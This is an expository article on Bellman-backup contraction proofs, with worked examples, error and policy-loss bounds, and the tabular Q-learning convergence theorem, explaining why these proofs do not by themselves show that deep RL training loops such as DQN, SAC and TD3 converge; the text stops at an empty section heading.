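# Bellman Contraction Proofs and the Convergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning

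## Bellman backups, deep RL training loops and the meanings of convergence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, without examples of correct behaviour. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) does this with neural networks. Its standard algorithms include the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels in 2013. They also include two 2018 methods for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, called soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3).

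Many deep RL algorithms build on the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. A backup replaces each estimate of long-run reward with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. An exact backup brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so repeating it leads to the correct values from any starting guess. Papers on deep RL often prove this property for the backup behind a new algorithm. The algorithm's training loop does not repeat the exact backup, so the proof does not by itself show that the loop converges, although readers often take it as evidence that it does. "Converges" also has several meanings.

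### Decision processes and backups

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state, a reward with mean r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

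The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the highest that any policy achieves. A policy is greedy with respect to a function Q if in every state it picks an action with the largest Q-value, and a policy that is greedy with respect to Q* is optimal. In the notation of Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, the two backups are

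(T^π Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with s′ drawn from P and a′ from π,

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)], with s′ drawn from P.

T^π is used to evaluate a fixed policy, a task called prediction in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) and in the field generally. T is used to find the best policy, a task called control. Q^π is the only bounded function that T^π leaves unchanged, and Q* is the only one that T leaves unchanged.

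A toy problem makes the arithmetic visible. There are two states, A and B, and no randomness. "Stay" earns 1 in A and 2 in B. "Go" moves to the other state and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0, repeated application of T gives:

| State, action | Start | 1 backup | 2 backups | 3 backups | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 17.2 |
| A, go | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.42 | 18 |
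| B, stay | 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.42 | 20 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 16.2 |
| Largest error | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 14.58 | 0 |

The entry 3.42, for instance, is 0 + 0.9 × 3.8, the zero reward for going from A to B plus the discounted best estimate at B from one backup earlier. Each backup multiplies the largest error by 0.9. The greedy policy is already optimal after three backups, going from A to B and staying there, although the values are still off by more than 14.

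### Contraction and Banach's theorem

A norm measures the size of a function, and the norm of the difference between two functions measures the distance between them. The sup norm ‖Q‖∞ is the largest absolute value of Q over all state-action pairs. A map F is a contraction in a given norm if a single number q below 1 satisfies ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖ for every pair x, y. If the inequality holds only with q = 1, F is a non-expansion. A fixed point is an x with F(x) = x.

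Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction F with factor q < 1 that maps a non-empty complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point x*. The sequence xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ) converges to x* from every starting point x₀, with ‖xₙ − x*‖ ≤ qⁿ‖x₀ − x*‖.

Each condition matters. Completeness means that every Cauchy sequence, one whose members get arbitrarily close to each other, has its limit inside the space. Halving is a contraction on the positive numbers, but its iterates converge to 0, which is not a positive number. The map must also send the space into itself so that it can be applied again. A single q < 1 must work for all pairs of points. The map x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards brings every two points closer together but has no fixed point, because its contraction factor approaches 1 as x grows. Finally, all distances must be measured in the same norm, since bounds in different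 norms do not simply multiply.

The convergence guarantee also requires applying the same map at every step. Take f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = x/2 + 1, both contractions with factor ½. The fixed point of f is 0 and that of g is 2. Applying them in turn produces a sequence that settles into alternating between 2/3 and 4/3, so it never converges. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) addresses this issue for training loops, proving that a sequence of different contractions does converge if they all share one fixed point and their factors stay bounded below 1.

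The exact Bellman backup T satisfies the conditions of Banach's fixed-point theorem. If rewards are at most R_max in absolute value, returns are at most R_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The bounded functions form a complete space under the sup norm, and T maps bounded functions to bounded functions. As Fan and colleagues note, ‖TQ − TQ′‖∞ ≤ γ‖Q − Q′‖∞, because taking a maximum cannot increase the largest difference between Q and Q′, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ.

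### The DQN loop, and what SAC and TD3 add

Repeating T exactly requires the transition probabilities and a separate entry for every state-action pair. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged this impractical for Atari, since a table does not generalise from one situation to another. Their network took in the last four screen images, 28,224 pixel values in all, and produced one value Q(s,a;θ) for each available action, where θ stands for the network's weights. In its now usual form the training loop is:

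```
initialise θ; copy θ⁻ ← θ; start with an empty replay memory D
repeat:
    in state s, take a random action with probability ε,
        otherwise the action with the largest Q(s,a;θ)
    store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in D
    sample a minibatch of transitions from D
    y ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)    (y ← r if the episode ended)
    θ ← θ + η · minibatch mean of (y − Q(s,a;θ)) · ∇Q(s,a;θ)
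    every K steps: θ⁻ ← θ
```

The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a frozen copy that supplies the training targets. The 2013 pseudocode computed y with the current weights, and the better-known 2015 version added the separate copy. The replay memory held the last million transitions. Sampling from it at random breaks up the correlation between consecutive screens and mixes data from many past versions of the policy.

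The update of θ is a semi-gradient step, which differentiates only Q(s,a;θ) and treats the target y as a constant, even though y is also an estimate from the network (bootstrapping). Because y changes whenever θ⁻ does, the full sequence of steps does not descend a single fixed objective, as *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) points out. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because its targets are fixed before training starts.

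*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which replaces the maximum over actions with an actor, a network that outputs an action and is trained to output actions with higher estimated value. TD3 trains two value networks (critics), uses the smaller of their two target values, adds clipped random noise to the target action, and updates the actor and the target networks once for every two critic steps.

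The version of SAC in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, but its actor is stochastic and its values include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. Its target networks are moving averages of the critics, and a further gradient step adjusts the weight of the bonus during training.

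### An approximate step is a backup and then a regression

Hold θ⁻ fixed, and suppose the replay memory yields the pair (s,a) with probability μ(s,a). The target y varies from sample to sample because rewards and next states do, but its mean for a given pair is exactly (TQ_θ⁻)(s,a). The expected squared loss therefore splits into two parts:

Σ μ(s,a) · [(TQ_θ⁻)(s,a) − Q_θ(s,a)]² + Σ μ(s,a) · Var(y | s,a).

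The variance term does not depend on θ, so minimising the loss is a regression on the exact backup TQ_θ⁻, with each state-action pair weighted by its frequency μ in the data. The best fit is ΠTQ_θ⁻, where Π maps a function to the closest representable function in μ-weighted squared distance. If every regression reached its optimum before the weights were next copied, the loop would be Q_{k+1} = ΠTQ_k, whereas exact value iteration is Q_{k+1} = TQ_k.

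Fan and colleagues analyse a simplified version of DQN, replacing replay with independent samples and assuming large batches. These simplifications reduce DQN to an older algorithm, neural fitted Q-iteration, in which each refresh of the target network corresponds to one step of value iteration.

The difficulty is that T is a contraction in the sup norm while Π minimises a weighted squared error. Consider a function class with one parameter w, whose values at two inputs are w and 2w, and fit it to the target (1, 1) with equal weights. The squared error (w − 1)² + (2w − 1)² is smallest at w = 0.6, so the fit is (0.6, 1.2). The target has sup norm 1 and the fit has sup norm 1.2, and a discount of 0.9 does not offset this increase, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. For linear classes, Π is at least a non-expansion in its own weighted norm. For neural networks even that can fail, because the set of functions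 a network can represent is curved and the closest one need not be unique.

The weights raise a separate problem, because a pair that never appears in the memory has μ = 0 and doesn't affect the fit, but its value can still enter a target through the maximum at s′. In a table, that value stays at its arbitrary initialization and the error spreads to the pair's predecessors, whereas in a network, the value changes as a side effect of updates to other pairs.

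Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data (data whose distribution differs from that of the policy under evaluation) are together known as the deadly triad. Lecture slides titled *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule of thumb that any two are fine, but with all three the parameters may diverge to infinity. DQN, SAC and TD3 have all three, so they risk instability, but whether it occurs depends on the details. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that Q-learning can be unstable even with a linear approximator, and that its behaviour with function approximation is still not fully understood. Josiah Hanna, in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, treats each ingredient as a matter of degree. Target networks and longer stretches of real reward reduce the bootstrapping, larger networks reduce how much an update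 affects unrelated inputs, and the choice of replay samples controls how far off-policy the data are.

### Where the loop departs from the exact backup

Compared with repeated application of T, the training loop changes several things at once.

- Sampled transitions stand in for expectations. With a maximum in the target, the noise does not average out. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger estimate is +0.5 on average. Fujimoto and colleagues trace overestimation in Q-learning to this effect and argue that it also occurs with an actor.
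- The regression stops early. DQN takes K gradient steps between copies, and, as Fujimoto and colleagues observe, a step on a small minibatch guarantees nothing about errors outside it. Some theory assumes the problem away: *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-known convergence result for fitted value iteration relies on a fit to the entire dataset at each round, where practice uses stochastic gradient descent.
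- The network can represent only some functions. TQ_θ⁻ is usually not among them, so the projection moves the result.
- The data shift as the policy changes. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best-rated action is to move left: samples from the left-hand side then dominate its training, until the rating flips and the data flip too. In the regression, μ changes from round to round, and Π changes with it.
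- The policy or the target moves. Every actor update in SAC and TD3 replaces T^π by the backup of a different policy, with a different fixed point. An actor is also only an approximate maximiser, and *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why that matters: with a near-optimal action in place of the true maximum, the backup need not be a contraction.

These departures interact. Van der Werf and colleagues study K steps on a frozen target, where each inner step contracts with factor q. This does not guarantee that the outer loop contracts, because their bound on the outer map falls below 1 only if the inner step's sensitivity to the frozen target is less than 1 − q. They derive q and the sensitivity from the features and the step size for a linear approximator, but assume the inequalities for a nonlinear one.

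### What "converges" can mean

End-to-end convergence means that the parameters, the value estimates or the policy of the whole sampled training loop settle to a limit. Convergence of each is a separate claim, and papers also use "convergence" for two weaker or different claims.

| Claim | In symbols | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded iterates | ‖θₜ‖ ≤ C for all t | Endless oscillation |
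| Converging parameters | θₜ → θ∞ | Whether the values at θ∞ are accurate |
| Converging values | Q_θₜ → Q∞ | Which function Q∞ is |
| A limit near Q* | ‖Q∞ − Q*‖ ≤ ε in a stated norm | Whether ε is small enough to rank the actions correctly |
| A good policy | Return close to the optimum | Whether values or parameters have settled |

A neural network's parameters can keep changing while the values it outputs stay the same. With the common ReLU activation, for example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weights that leave it does not change the output.

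Learned values can also converge to something other than Q*. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give conditions under which Q-learning with linear function approximation converges with probability 1 when a fixed policy gathers the data. The limit is the fixed point of a Bellman-like operator, and its distance from Q* depends on the features. Proofs of convergence to Q* tend to assume that the network can represent it, a condition called realizability. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) assumes that some weights reproduce Q* exactly and proves that DQN's weights approach them, up to an error that typically falls as one over the square root of the number of samples.

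Accurate values do not guarantee a good policy either. In state A of the toy problem, going is worth 18 and staying is worth 17.2. Underestimating the first and overestimating the second by only 0.5 reverses their ranking. An agent that then stays in A for ever collects a return of 10 instead of 18. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, describe worse behaviour for Q-learning and its relative SARSA with function approximation: policies that oscillate, and separate runs whose parameters converge to different limits, possibly including one that gives the worst policy.

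Papers differ in how clearly they separate these claims. An appendix of *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) headed "Convergence" proves that a restricted backup is a γ-contraction, then assumes finitely many state-action pairs, infinitely many updates of each pair, and suitably shrinking step sizes, which are the conditions for convergence with a table of values. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) is more careful. Its theorem concerns how well networks approximate successive Bellman iterates, and it states that this is not a full convergence guarantee for practical sampled Q-learning. For DQN, SAC and TD3, the question is therefore which of the five claims in the table follow from a proof that the exact backup is a contraction, and what else the others require.

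## What contraction proves about exact backups

The contraction property of the Bellman backup is much older than deep RL. In *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas traces the sup-norm version to Denardo in 1967. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the definition of the backup, so it doesn't involve data, a network or a learning rate.

### The proof

Let Q and Q′ be two bounded functions, and let d = ‖Q − Q′‖∞ be the largest gap between them. For a fixed policy π and any pair (s,a):

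```
|(T^π Q)(s,a) − (T^π Q′)(s,a)|
  = γ |E[Q(s′,a′) − Q′(s′,a′)]|     the rewards cancel
  ≤ γ E|Q(s′,a′) − Q′(s′,a′)|       the size of an average is at most the average size
  ≤ γ d                             no gap exceeds the largest gap
```

The last line is the same for every pair (s,a), so ‖T^πQ − T^πQ′‖∞ ≤ γd.

The optimality operator T needs one more fact, which is that the maxima of two functions f and g differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions. Let action b maximise f. Then max f − max g ≤ f(b) − g(b), because g(b) is at most max g, and f(b) − g(b) is at most the largest gap. Swapping f and g bounds the difference from the other side. The proof for T then runs as before:

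```
|(TQ)(s,a) − (TQ′)(s,a)|
  = γ |E[max Q(s′,·) − max Q′(s′,·)]|
  ≤ γ E[max |Q(s′,·) − Q′(s′,·)|]
  ≤ γ d
```

γ is the smallest possible contraction factor. Adding a constant c to every entry of Q adds exactly γc to every entry of TQ, so an error that is equal everywhere shrinks by a factor of γ. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) proves this shift identity for T^π, along with the contraction, on state spaces that may be infinite. The assumptions are a discount below 1, bounded rewards and an exact expectation at every state-action pair.

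### The rate of exact value iteration

Banach's theorem turns the inequality into three results. A bounded fixed point exists, it is unique, and repeating the exact backup n times from any bounded start Q₀ gives

‖TⁿQ₀ − Q*‖∞ ≤ γⁿ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞.

Cutting the error a hundredfold requires γⁿ ≤ 0.01, or n ≥ ln 100 / ln(1/γ). That is 44 backups for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and all estimates starting at 0, the initial error is at most 100, so 459 backups bring it below 1. Each backup updates every state-action pair.

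Q* is unknown, so this error can't be computed directly, but the exact backup lets us compute the Bellman error C = ‖Q − TQ‖∞, the largest change that one more backup would make. By the triangle inequality, ‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ C + γ‖Q − Q*‖∞, and therefore ‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ C/(1 − γ). *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that, for a fixed policy, the largest value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). With C = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it can be anywhere from about 0.05 to 10. The error reaches the upper bound when every value is off by the same amount, and the lower bound when two states lead to each other and have errors of equal size and opposite sign. A small Bellman error is therefore weak evidence of accurate values when γ is close to 1.

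### Backups with errors

Suppose each backup comes out slightly wrong, so that Qₙ₊₁ = TQₙ + eₙ with ‖eₙ‖∞ ≤ ηₙ. Write Eₙ for ‖Qₙ − Q*‖∞. Since TQ* = Q*,

Eₙ₊₁ = ‖TQₙ + eₙ − TQ*‖∞ ≤ ‖TQₙ − TQ*‖∞ + ‖eₙ‖∞ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ.

If no ηₙ exceeds η, unrolling the recursion gives

Eₙ ≤ γⁿE₀ + η(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) ≤ γⁿE₀ + η/(1 − γ).

If each backup adds an error of at most η, the starting error fades with repeated backups, and the remaining error is at most η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10. At an error of 50, contraction removes at least 0.5 per backup and the backup's own error adds at most 0.1, so the estimates improve. At an error of 10, contraction is only guaranteed to remove 0.1, which the backup's own error can add back, so further improvement is no longer guaranteed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 100, so an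 error of 10 is a tenth of the whole range.

Errors with a consistent sign reach this floor. If every backup is 0.1 too high at every pair, the iteration settles at Q* + 10. If the error at every pair instead alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one backup to the next, the estimates end up swinging between about 0.05 above Q* and 0.05 below it. The recursion gives the same bound in both cases because it contains only the size of the errors. Errors with a consistent sign are the greater concern for DQN, since taking a maximum over noisy estimates pushes targets upwards. The alternating case also shows that estimates can stay very close to Q*, well within the floor, without converging.

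If ηₙ shrinks to zero, so does Eₙ. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) apply the recursion to target networks in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. They treat all the gradient steps between two copies of the weights as one inexact backup with expected error ηₙ. The bound above then holds in expectation, and they prove convergence to Q* with probability 1 if the ηₙ have a finite sum. Early backups can therefore be crude, but later ones must be increasingly precise. For this reason, Weissmann and colleagues propose lengthening the interval between copies geometrically as training proceeds, and they prove that in the tabular case a constant interval needs more samples by a logarithmic factor.

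### From value error to policy loss

An agent uses Q-values only to choose actions, so what matters in the end is how much return it loses by being greedy with respect to an inaccurate Q. Let ‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ε. In state s, let a* be an optimal action and b the action that Q ranks highest. Then

Q*(s,a*) − ε ≤ Q(s,a*) ≤ Q(s,b) ≤ Q*(s,b) + ε,

so b is at most 2ε worse than a*, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. It does not, because it is greedy with respect to the same Q in the next state too. If L is the largest loss over all states, then L ≤ 2ε + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

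Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove this bound and a slightly tighter one, 2γε/(1 − γ), for an agent that has approximate state values and looks one step ahead with a known model. They credit Bertsekas with the original 1987 result and describe the loss as about twice the approximation error at each time step. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the tighter bound to agents that replace the expectation over next states with a measure of risk.

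With the floor of 10 from the inexact recursion and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 2 × 10/0.01 = 2,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound rules out no policy. For the bound to drop below 100, ε must be under 0.5, which by the recursion requires η below 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε must be 0.005 and η must be 0.00005, which is 1/2,000 of the 0.1 assumed above.

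The bound on the policy's loss is tight, so these numbers don't come from a loose proof. Take a single state with two actions that both lead back to it, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, the true action values are 100 and 99. Errors of 0.5 can make both estimates 99.5, and an agent that always breaks the tie the wrong way gets a return of 0 instead of 100. This loss of 100 equals the bound, 2 × 0.5/0.01.

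The worst case needn't occur. In the toy problem with states A and B, the greedy policy was already optimal after three backups, when the largest value error was 14.58. Errors can be large without affecting the policy; adding 10 to every value, for example, doesn't change how the actions rank. For exact value iteration in a finite MDP, the contraction rate also guarantees an optimal greedy policy after finitely many backups, once the error is less than half the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. In the toy problem the smallest gap is 0.8, in state A, so the guarantee needs an error below 0.4, which takes 38 backups from a starting error of 20.

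Singh and Yee caution that a policy with a small loss in discounted return can still fail at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away. At γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.00003 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses almost no discounted return. Singh and Yee also note that their result does not address whether a learning method reaches good approximations.

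### A backup that changes at every step

Value iteration repeats one operator, but in SAC and TD3 each actor update replaces it. Even if every backup were exact, the iteration would be Qₙ₊₁ = FₙQₙ, where each Fₙ is a γ-contraction with its own fixed point Qₙ*. Let σ be the most that the fixed point moves in one step. By the triangle inequality,

‖Qₙ₊₁ − Qₙ₊₁*‖∞ ≤ ‖FₙQₙ − FₙQₙ*‖∞ + ‖Qₙ* − Qₙ₊₁*‖∞ ≤ γ‖Qₙ − Qₙ*‖∞ + σ.

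This is the inexact recursion with drift in place of error, so the estimates eventually stay within σ/(1 − γ) of the current fixed point. If each step also has an error of up to η, the long-run distance is at most (η + σ)/(1 − γ). *Asynchronous and Distributed Tracking of Time-Varying Fixed Points* (Bernstein and Dall'Anese, 2018) proves this combined bound for general contractions.

Zhang shows that if two successive operators differ by at most δ on every function in the relevant range, their fixed points differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). The tracking floor in terms of δ is therefore δ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, an operator that changes by 0.001 per step can move its fixed point by 0.1 per step, and the estimates can trail the fixed point by 10. This lag occurs if the reward for every state-action pair rises by 0.001 per step for long enough.

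A small change in policy can move the fixed point a long way. Consider a state with two actions, neither of which gives any reward: "stay" returns to the same state, and "exit" leads to a state with value 100. At γ = 0.99, "stay" has a value of 0 under a policy that never exits and about 49 under a policy that exits with probability 0.01. A shift of one percentage point in the policy therefore moves the value of "stay" by about half its possible range. Changing SAC's temperature α, the weight of its entropy bonus, also moves the fixed point. If the policy has an entropy of 2 in every state, raising α by 0.01 raises the fixed point by 0.99 × 0.02/0.01 = 1.98 everywhere. In DQN, each refresh of the target weights θ⁻ similarly moves the target of the single gradient steps.

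More backups between policy changes reduce the lag. With m exact backups for each change, the distance just after a change is eventually at most σ/(1 − γᵐ). For γ = 0.99, the bound is 100σ when m = 1, about 50σ when m = 2 (the ratio of critic steps to actor steps in TD3), and close to σ when m = 459. These figures assume exact backups, which TD3 does not perform.

A bound on tracking error does not imply convergence. Alternating between the maps x/2 and x/2 + 1 produces iterates that never converge. Here σ is 2 and the tracking bound is 4, while the actual distance to the next map's fixed point approaches 4/3. If the drift shrinks to zero, the estimates approach the current fixed point, but that point may keep moving without converging. For example, drifts of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. If the drifts have a finite sum, the fixed points converge, and the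 estimates converge to the same limit.

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) studies a learner that has only noisy, possibly time-correlated observations of each map. Its measure of drift sums the squared movements of the fixed point, so one jump of length 1 counts as 1, while the same distance spread evenly over 100 steps counts as 0.01.

### Why the norm matters

The tracking argument measures every distance in the same norm. For exact Bellman backups this is harmless, since every T^π contracts in the sup norm with the same factor γ. Two different starting functions that go through the same sequence of backups get closer by a factor of γ per step, whatever the sequence of policies, and with bounded rewards the values stay bounded. Operators that contract in different norms have no such protection. Consider

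A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose Aᵀ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

For a vector (x, y), A shrinks the norm max(|x|, 10|y|) by a factor of at least 0.7, because |0.5x + 2y| is at most 0.5 + 0.2 times that norm. By symmetry, Aᵀ shrinks max(10|x|, |y|) by the same factor. Each matrix on its own drives every vector to zero. Their product is

AAᵀ = [[4.25, 1], [1, 0.25]],

with eigenvalues (4.5 ± √20)/2, or about 4.49 and 0.014. The spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue in absolute size, is therefore 4.49. Starting from (1, 0) and applying Aᵀ and then A gives (4.25, 1), and a second round gives (19.06, 4.5). Vectors grow about 4.49-fold with every further round.

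Each matrix is a contraction in its own norm, but the norms of the same vector can differ by a factor of up to 10. Switching norms can therefore increase the measured size of a vector tenfold, and one contraction by 0.7 doesn't offset that. Applying the same matrix seven times before each switch would offset it, since 0.7⁷ × 10 is about 0.82.

*Polynomial Norms* (2017) gives a more extreme example, the matrix [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and its transpose. Each has spectral radius 0, and applying either one twice sends every vector to zero, yet their product has an eigenvalue of 4. The joint spectral radius, introduced by Rota and Strang in 1960, is the largest long-run growth rate per step over all possible sequences of the matrices. Every sequence converges to zero exactly when this radius is below 1. In that case, a lemma in *Data-driven stability analysis of switched affine systems* (2021) states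 that all the matrices contract in a single norm. No algorithm can decide in general whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, even for two matrices.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed contraction proof as evidence of divergence. In *Lecture 5*, notes from a deep RL course at the National University of Singapore, Si and Goh (2019) observe that the backup contracts in the sup norm and the projection Π in a squared-error norm. They infer that ΠT contracts in no norm and that fitted value iteration, which applies ΠT repeatedly, does not converge. Neither inference holds. An operator that fails to contract in one or two norms may still contract in another and converge. The matrix A, for example, is not a contraction in the sup norm, where it takes (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), but it contracts in a different norm and its powers converge to zero.

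### What a training loop still needs

The contraction inequality holds for every MDP with bounded rewards and a discount below 1, including those where Q-learning with function approximation diverges. The inequality alone therefore cannot show whether a training loop is stable. Proving that the loop converges also requires facts about the learner, starting with a bound on η.

That bound must cover every state-action pair, whereas a training loss averages over the data. Suppose one pair in the replay memory appears once in a million samples and its estimate differs from its backup by 100, while all other estimates are exact. The mean squared error is then 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. Someone monitoring the loss might take η to be 0.1, but in the sup norm it is 100, which implies a floor of 10,000. For a table, the standard conditions on sampling and step sizes remove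 this problem, although Rawat notes that the guaranteed rate is then sublinear instead of geometric.

With a function approximator, the update error ηₙ may also grow with the estimates, because the projection can magnify a function in the sup norm. Suppose ηₙ ≤ u + vEₙ for some constants u and v, where Eₙ is the value error. The recursion becomes Eₙ₊₁ ≤ (γ + v)Eₙ + u, which bounds the long-run value error by u/(1 − γ − v) only if v is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the part of the update error that scales with the value error must stay under 1% of it for this bound to hold. The one-parameter fit of (0.6, 1.2) to the target (1, 1) has a sup-norm error of 0.4, which is 40% of the target's norm.

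## Convergence proofs for sampled learning with a table

When a learner stores a separate number for every state-action pair, the contraction property does lead to an end-to-end convergence theorem. The algorithm is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) it changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

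The step size α lies between 0 and 1. DQN uses the same rule but adds a network, a replay memory and a target copy. A table can represent every function, so the projection Π changes nothing, and updating one state-action pair does not change any other entry.

### A contraction step plus noise

Adding and subtracting the exact backup (TQ)(s,a) turns the update into

The Q-learning update can be written as Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α (TQ)(s,a) + α w, where w = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − (TQ)(s,a).

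The first two terms move the entry part of the way towards its exact backup. The term w is noise with mean zero given everything that happened before the transition, because r and s′ are drawn from the MDP's own probabilities. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, stress that the zero mean depends on using action values. One sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the backup for Q because the maximum is inside the expectation, whereas in the backup for state values it is outside.

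The noise w has mean zero only relative to the current table, so it is consistent with the overestimation described earlier. The table contains noise from past updates, and taking the maximum turns that noise into an upward bias. The bias disappears only if the noise in the table fades.

### The theorem and its conditions

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first detailed proof. They assume finitely many states and actions, and bounded rewards. If α₁, α₂, … are the step sizes at successive visits to a pair, then for every pair

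α₁ + α₂ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + … < ∞.

Under these conditions every entry converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1, from any starting table.

The infinite sum implies that the learner visits every pair infinitely often, since finitely many steps below 1 can't add up to infinity. It also shrinks the weight of the starting guess, which is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ) after n visits, to zero. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, this weight never falls below one half. The finite sum of squares makes the noise fade, because a step of size α adds noise with variance proportional to α². Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

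The theorem allows any policy to gather the data as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, and a transition need not start where the previous one ended. Q-learning with a table can therefore bootstrap on off-policy data and still converge. Watkins and Dayan warn that it may not converge correctly with other representations.

The entries of a table are its parameters, so parameters and values converge together. As with exact value iteration, the greedy policy becomes optimal after finitely many updates, though the number of updates is now random. All five meanings of "converges" therefore hold for the table and its greedy policy. The agent gathering the data must keep trying other actions, so its return can stay below optimal.

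### How the proofs work

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game in which each card records one experience and its step size. The experiences are stacked in the order they occurred, above a bottom card that holds the starting guesses. To take action a in state s, a player discards cards from the top until one matches that pair. With probability equal to the card's step size, the player collects the recorded reward and moves to the recorded next state, keeping only the cards below. Otherwise, the player discards that card too and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting guess for that pair and stops.

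The Q-learning estimate after n updates is exactly the optimal value of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP. Discounting makes the late moves near the bottom of the deck negligible, so the game's optimal values also converge to those of the MDP.

As Watkins and Dayan note, the game also shows that a learner that endlessly replays a fixed memory finds the optimal values for the recorded sample, which may differ from those of the real environment. Suppose a state has one action that leads back to it, with a reward of +1 or −1 at equal odds. If 55 of 100 recorded rewards are +1, the average is 0.1, and with γ = 0.99 replay leads to a value of 10, while the true value is 0.

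Jaakkola and colleagues prove the theorem using stochastic approximation, the study of iterations that solve equations using noisy evaluations. They require the mean update to contract towards the solution in a weighted sup norm and the noise variance to grow no faster than the square of the error. Exact backups satisfy the contraction requirement.

Classical convergence proofs show that a smooth measure of error, such as the squared Euclidean distance, shrinks on average. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, explains that this approach does not suffice because the Bellman backup in general contracts only in the sup norm, which is not smooth. Tsitsiklis proves that the table stays bounded, then that it eventually stays within each of a series of shrinking boxes.

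If γ = 0.9 and no error exceeds 20 from some time on, every exact backup is within 18 of Q*, so each entry drifts towards that range. The conditions on the step sizes make the accumulated noise small, say at most 0.9, from some later time on. Eventually no error exceeds 19.8, and the argument repeats with this smaller bound. The bounds shrink to zero, though the proof gives no limit on how long each round takes.

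This proof allows rewards that are unbounded but have finite variance. It also allows the choice of the next state-action pair to depend on past data, and updates to use outdated table entries as long as each old value eventually stops being used.

### How slow convergence can be

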